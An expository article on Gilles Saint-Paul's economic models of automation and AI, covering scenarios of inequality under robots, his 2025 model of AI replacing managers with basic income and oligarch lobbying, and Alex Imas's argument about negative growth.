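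The rentier scenario starts with a welfare state in which some families save part of their transfers and leave the money to their children. Inherited wealth grows as fast as the stock of robots, so more and more people live off what they own and vote against redistribution. Once there are enough of them, the welfare state collapses, and families without an inheritance have almost no income and cannot build up wealth. An inheritance tax could prevent this, as could a rule that puts part of each transfer into a locked account for the recipient's descendants. Saint-Paul saw no reason to expect voters to support either measure, since only the poor of future generations would benefit.

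With no redistribution, wages could fall below what people need to survive. In this Malthusian scenario, the population shrinks through war, famine and disease until only robot owners are left. Saint-Paul thought poorer countries and some dictatorships were most at risk, while welfare states could protect people in the West. The survivors might then become richer than Westerners, because they would have more robots per person. They would lose this advantage if they had many children and divided the robots among them, or if looting and corruption made ownership insecure.

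In the virtual scenario, wages fall but so does the cost of living. Better farming makes food cheap, and virtual reality replaces travel, entertainment and expensive furniture. One weakness is that people buy many of these things partly for status, but Saint-Paul suggests that success in video games could provide that instead. A harder problem is that wages halve each time robot productivity doubles, while people still need real food. The population survives only if the cost of real necessities falls as fast as wages do.

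### Schools and a share in the robots

Education would lose most of its economic value in this world. Saint-Paul argues that schools mainly teach standardised mental tasks, which are among the easiest to automate. They could try to teach creativity and complex communication instead, but he doubts that a standardised system can. People would increasingly study for pleasure, and he questions whether education should then remain free and compulsory.

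Saint-Paul argues that schools today give everyone some skills so that they can avoid poverty, and that if robots replace skills as a source of income, the equivalent policy is to give every citizen a share of the robots. In 2018 he told CNRS News that this would reduce inequality, because for the past forty years or so the economy had favoured people who did well at school.

His rentier scenario suggests that giving out robots once would not be enough. Some families would keep their shares and add to them, but others would sell, leaving their children to start with nothing. The state would probably have to give each new generation its own share or stop people from selling.

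## Limited demand and the 2025 model of artificial intelligence

In the robot essay, Saint-Paul raised the problem that a few rich owners could not consume everything machines might make. He had been working on limits to demand for well over a decade by then. In *Distribution and Growth in an Economy with Limited Needs* (Saint-Paul, 2006), people want only so much of any one good but always welcome new ones. As productivity increases, wages first rise and then fall because, according to the 2001 working paper, customers who have nearly enough of a good care less about its price, so its monopoly maker can charge more.

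In *Secular satiation*, Saint-Paul (2021) showed that markets may not generate enough new goods to keep people wanting more. Depending on people's expectations, the economy can become a "consumption society" with long working hours and fast growth or a "leisure society" with short hours and slow growth. In the 2017 version, he compared this contrast to the one between America and Europe.

In *The educated class and the fragility of consumer society*, Saint-Paul (2023) examined who buys mass-produced goods. Large-scale industry needs managers, whose high pay creates demand for its products, so a consumer society can sustain itself but can also collapse and recover in cycles.

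### What happens when AI replaces the managers

Saint-Paul uses the same framework in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) to ask what happens if AI does the managers' work. The manuscript dates from October 2024, and IZA issued it in February 2025. EconPapers' record of the paper, updated in May 2026, lists no journal version. There seems to be no published reply to the paper and no later public statement about it by Saint-Paul.

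The model assumes a hierarchy of needs, in which people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities and adding luxuries only as their income rises. Each person buys one unit of each good until their money runs out. The number of customers for a good therefore depends on how many people earn enough to reach it. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used this idea in 1989 to study how income distribution affects industrialisation.

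Each good can be made with an old or a modern technology. Anyone can use the old technology, which needs ordinary labour costing cO per unit. The modern technology costs only cN per unit, but the firm must also employ a fixed number of skilled staff, however much it sells. The modern technology for each good has a single owner. Saint-Paul calls these owners oligarchs because he assumes they also control policy.

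An oligarch charges cO, the highest price he can ask before producers with the old technology undercut him. Saint-Paul points out in his slides from September 2024 that the oligarch has no reason to charge less, since most of his customers would buy the good anyway. He earns cO − cN on each unit, which must cover the salaries of his skilled staff. Makers of luxuries can pay these salaries only if the middle class is large, and in this model the middle class is the skilled staff of all the firms.

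AI then replaces all of these staff. A single firm gains from this because it saves the salaries and loses hardly any customers. But once every firm does it, no firm needs skilled workers and the wage for skill falls to zero. Former managers earn only the ordinary wage and stop buying luxuries. Makers of necessities keep all their customers and no longer pay for skilled staff, while makers of luxuries lose their mass market.

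### A tax that creates customers

A universal basic income could bring some of these customers back. In the model it is an equal cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on profits. Write l for a worker's income from ordinary labour, t for the tax rate and z for the basic income. Every worker can then buy (l + z) / cO goods. Each of these goods earns a profit of cO − cN per worker, so the tax raises t(cO − cN) for every good sold. Putting the two together gives

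number of mass-produced goods = l / (cO(1 − t) + t cN).

If l = 1, cO = 1 and cN = 0.5, then without a tax workers buy 1 unit of goods and total profit is 0.5. The goods lie on a continuous scale, so "1 unit" means all goods from the start of the scale to point 1, and "good 1.2" lies a little further along.

With a tax of one third, the range grows to 1.2, the basic income is 0.2 and total profit after tax is 0.4. The first round of tax raises only 0.17. Workers spend this on further goods, whose makers also earn profits and pay tax, and these later rounds bring the total tax raised to 0.2. The maker of good 1.2 now earns 0.33 instead of nothing. A maker of necessities also earns 0.33, down from 0.5 before the tax.

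The example needs an economy without AI for comparison, to show whether oligarchs would want AI at all. In this economy, 60% of people are skilled and earn 0.5 more than the ordinary wage, and each firm spends 0.2 on skilled staff. These figures are illustrative, but they meet the model's conditions. Skilled workers can buy goods up to 1.5 on the scale, and everyone else up to 1.

Saint-Paul calls the policy of keeping the economy this way post-Fordism. The government blocks or curbs AI so that skilled workers keep their jobs and can go on buying mass-produced goods. In the neo-Fordist scenario of 2017, firms paid people to do pointless work, but here firms need their managers as long as they cannot use AI.

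| Policy | Range of mass-produced goods | Profit on a necessity | Profit on good 1.2 | Profit on good 1.5 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Fordism (no AI) | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| AI, no tax | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AI, tax of one third | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AI, tax of two thirds | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Without a tax, AI lowers total output in this example from 1.65 to 1.5, about 9%, even though it saves firms money. Everyone still has work, but more of the economy's income goes to oligarchs, who spend it on so many different goods that none of them has a mass market. Workers have to make these goods with the old technology, which takes twice as much labour.

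In the model, AI harms only some capitalists, although the paper's introduction describes it as a possible threat to the capitalist class as well as to workers. Total profit rises from 0.35 to 0.5 in the example, and Saint-Paul proves for a broader version of the model that AI without redistribution always raises the oligarchs' combined profits. Skilled workers and the firms that sold luxuries to them lose, while unskilled workers earn the same as before.

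### One decisive oligarch

Saint-Paul first supposes that policy follows the interests of a single "decisive" oligarch, much as it follows those of the median voter in some models of elections. If this oligarch produces a necessity, he allows AI and sets no tax, because everyone can already afford his product.

A maker of luxuries also allows AI, but he sets a tax just high enough for workers to afford his good. For the maker of good 1.2, that tax is one third, which leaves him with 0.33 instead of the 0.10 he would earn by blocking AI. The maker of good 1.5 needs a tax of two thirds and still earns 0.17, compared with 0.10 under post-Fordism. Owners of goods higher on the scale than the decisive oligarch's get nothing from this, since he has no reason to raise the tax further.

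Makers of luxuries would rather pay a heavy tax than salaries because the salaries of skilled staff give a middle-class income to only 60% of people, whereas a basic income can give it to everyone. Each additional person with that income costs 0.5, or 0.33 per firm when firms across the whole range of 1.5 share the cost. That person also buys one more unit from each luxury maker, which earns 0.5 on it before tax, so these firms would like everyone to be middle class.

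The result changes if the state cannot collect enough tax. If the highest workable tax rate is one half, workers can afford goods only up to 1.33. The maker of good 1.5 would then have no mass market under AI, so he would block the technology.

Saint-Paul proves all this for an economy with two levels of skill. With many levels and no limit on taxes, his proof covers firms whose goods everyone buys and firms whose goods are only just worth mass-producing. He could not prove it for the firms in between, but he found no exception in a large number of numerical cases.

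### Oligarchs who bid for policy

The outcome is different if oligarchs compete by offering money to a politician. Each offers one sum for allowing AI and another for banning it, and the politician, who cares only about the money, chooses the policy with the larger total. Economists call this a menu auction. Oligarchs on the losing side will offer everything they stand to gain, so the policy with the highest combined profit wins.

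Suppose everyone expects a tax of one third if the government allows AI. Combined profits are then 0.40 with AI and 0.35 without it, so AI goes ahead. If they expect a tax of two thirds, combined profits with AI are only 0.25, so the oligarchs have it blocked. The threshold in this example is about 46%, at which the basic income costs the firms as much as the skilled salaries did.

High expected taxes also reverse which firms support AI. With no tax, makers of necessities pay for AI and makers of luxuries pay to stop it. With a tax of two thirds, a maker of necessities would earn 0.17 under AI and 0.30 under a ban, so it prefers the ban. The maker of good 1.5 would now prefer AI, because the basic income gives it more customers than the old middle class did.

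If the tax itself is open to bidding, it falls to zero. In the example, each euro that workers receive adds only 50 cents to profits, so oligarchs as a group always lose by paying the tax. Makers of necessities outbid the rest, and the economy ends up with AI but no basic income or mass market for luxuries.

The exception is if owners value the survival of their firms as well as their profits. More firms survive under post-Fordism, so this favours a ban on AI. In the example, the ban would win regardless of the tax the oligarchs expected if each owner valued survival at more than 0.3, the profit a maker of necessities earns under post-Fordism. This is a demanding condition, though founders and family owners may well care that much.

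Saint-Paul suggests that post-Fordism may also be the easier promise to keep, because a firm can try to avoid a profit tax but cannot produce without paying its staff. He adds that this advantage disappears if firms can evade the ban on AI just as easily. They would have a strong incentive to try, since a maker of luxuries who secretly replaced his staff would save 0.2, tripling his profit from 0.1 to 0.3. A voluntary agreement not to use AI, which the paper mentions as a possibility, therefore looks much less likely to last than a law.

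### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model goes straight from an economy in which firms need skilled staff to one in which they need none. If AI replaced only some of them, the middle class would shrink but not disappear, and fewer makers of luxuries would lose their market. New kinds of skilled work could have the same effect. The model also assumes that AI can do skilled work, such as running a company, but not ordinary labour, such as packing boxes. If robots could do both, the questions in the 2017 essay would arise again.

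Workers have no political power in the model, which Saint-Paul thinks is arguably a fair description of modern societies. If they did, they would vote to tax profits, and skilled workers would vote to block AI, just as insiders vote to keep job protection in his earlier work. Excluding them lets him ask whether businesses would ever choose these policies out of self-interest.

But this makes the bleakest result, zero redistribution, a weak guide to what democracies would do. If workers in the example could set the tax, they would raise it towards 100% and could then buy almost 2 units of goods. Saint-Paul partly acknowledges this, noting that popular pressure might force redistribution, in which case makers of necessities would try to block AI instead.

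The assumption that no rival can use the AI is probably the most important. Saint-Paul makes it deliberately, to rule out the possibility that an oligarch wants to block AI to keep competitors out. It also means that prices never fall. Customers still pay cO even though AI eliminates the firm's largest fixed cost.

If rivals could combine the AI with the modern technology, they could undercut the oligarch until the price fell to cN. This is an inference from the model, not one of Saint-Paul's results. Without any tax or basic income, workers in the example could then buy 2 units instead of 1, more than even skilled workers could buy before AI. The oligarchs' profits would disappear.

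Whether this happens depends on what protects the oligarch from competition. Many firms can rent the same AI model, so access to AI alone will rarely keep rivals out, but patents, private data, brands and large networks of users might. The paper's bleak conclusion therefore requires strong monopolies as well as powerful AI, and competition policy could matter as much as the choice between a basic income and a ban.

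### Imas on whether AI could shrink the economy

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas raises a similar concern with a different argument. Imas assumes that workers spend most of any extra income, while owners, who already have nearly all they want, spend little of theirs. If AI moves income from workers to owners, total spending can fall, and firms then leave machines idle.

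In Saint-Paul's numerical example, workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners 20%. The labour share drops from 60% to 5% while AI cuts prices by 30%. People buy only slightly more in response to the lower prices, and output falls by almost 48%. In a version with investment, firms would have to invest over 50% of output, up from 15%, to keep the economy at its old size.

Imas nevertheless thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely. He expects automation to be gradual, people to find new things to want and governments to step in before output falls. He also argues that the labour share would have to fall a very long way before this happened. His own figures weaken this last point, because with the same small boost from lower prices and no investment, output would start to shrink once the labour share fell below about 57%. So the argument depends mainly on people wanting more as prices fall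 and on owners investing what they do not spend.

Only some of these replies work against Saint-Paul. New products for the rich would not help, because his oligarchs never run out of things to buy and already spend everything they earn. There are too few of them to give any product a mass market. Gradual automation is a better reply, because his result depends on the middle class disappearing. A government response is also a better reply, though his model gives a reason to doubt it where business controls policy.

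Imas would like a public investment fund to pay everyone a dividend, and he would not let people sell their stakes. In Saint-Paul's model, a fund that owned a third of every firm would have the same effect as a one-third tax on profits. It would therefore face the same opposition from makers of necessities.

### The premise in late 2026

AI has become much better at skilled work since Saint-Paul wrote the paper. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index was introduced, and scores have risen steeply since. This progress makes Saint-Paul's premise more plausible, but the index covers separate projects that a freelancer can deliver online, so it does not measure whether a firm could do without its managers.

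The US economy shows no sign of a collapse in demand. *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA* (Furman, 2026) argues that the AI boom has added to demand in an economy that the Federal Reserve already considered at full employment, with inflation above its target. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Adding the boom in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. He sees only slight and debatable signs that AI has made the economy more productive.

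Saint-Paul's model has no investment or stock market, and it compares the economy before and after AI has replaced all skilled workers. Strong demand during a building boom is therefore not evidence against it. The model also predicts a fall in the labour share. The US labour share has declined since about 2000, but this is weak evidence for the model because much of the decline came before AI could do skilled work.

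Better evidence would come from skilled workers' pay and sales of what they buy. If Saint-Paul is right, salaries for managers and professionals should fall towards those of less-skilled workers. Firms that sell to the middle class should then lose customers, while makers of necessities do well.
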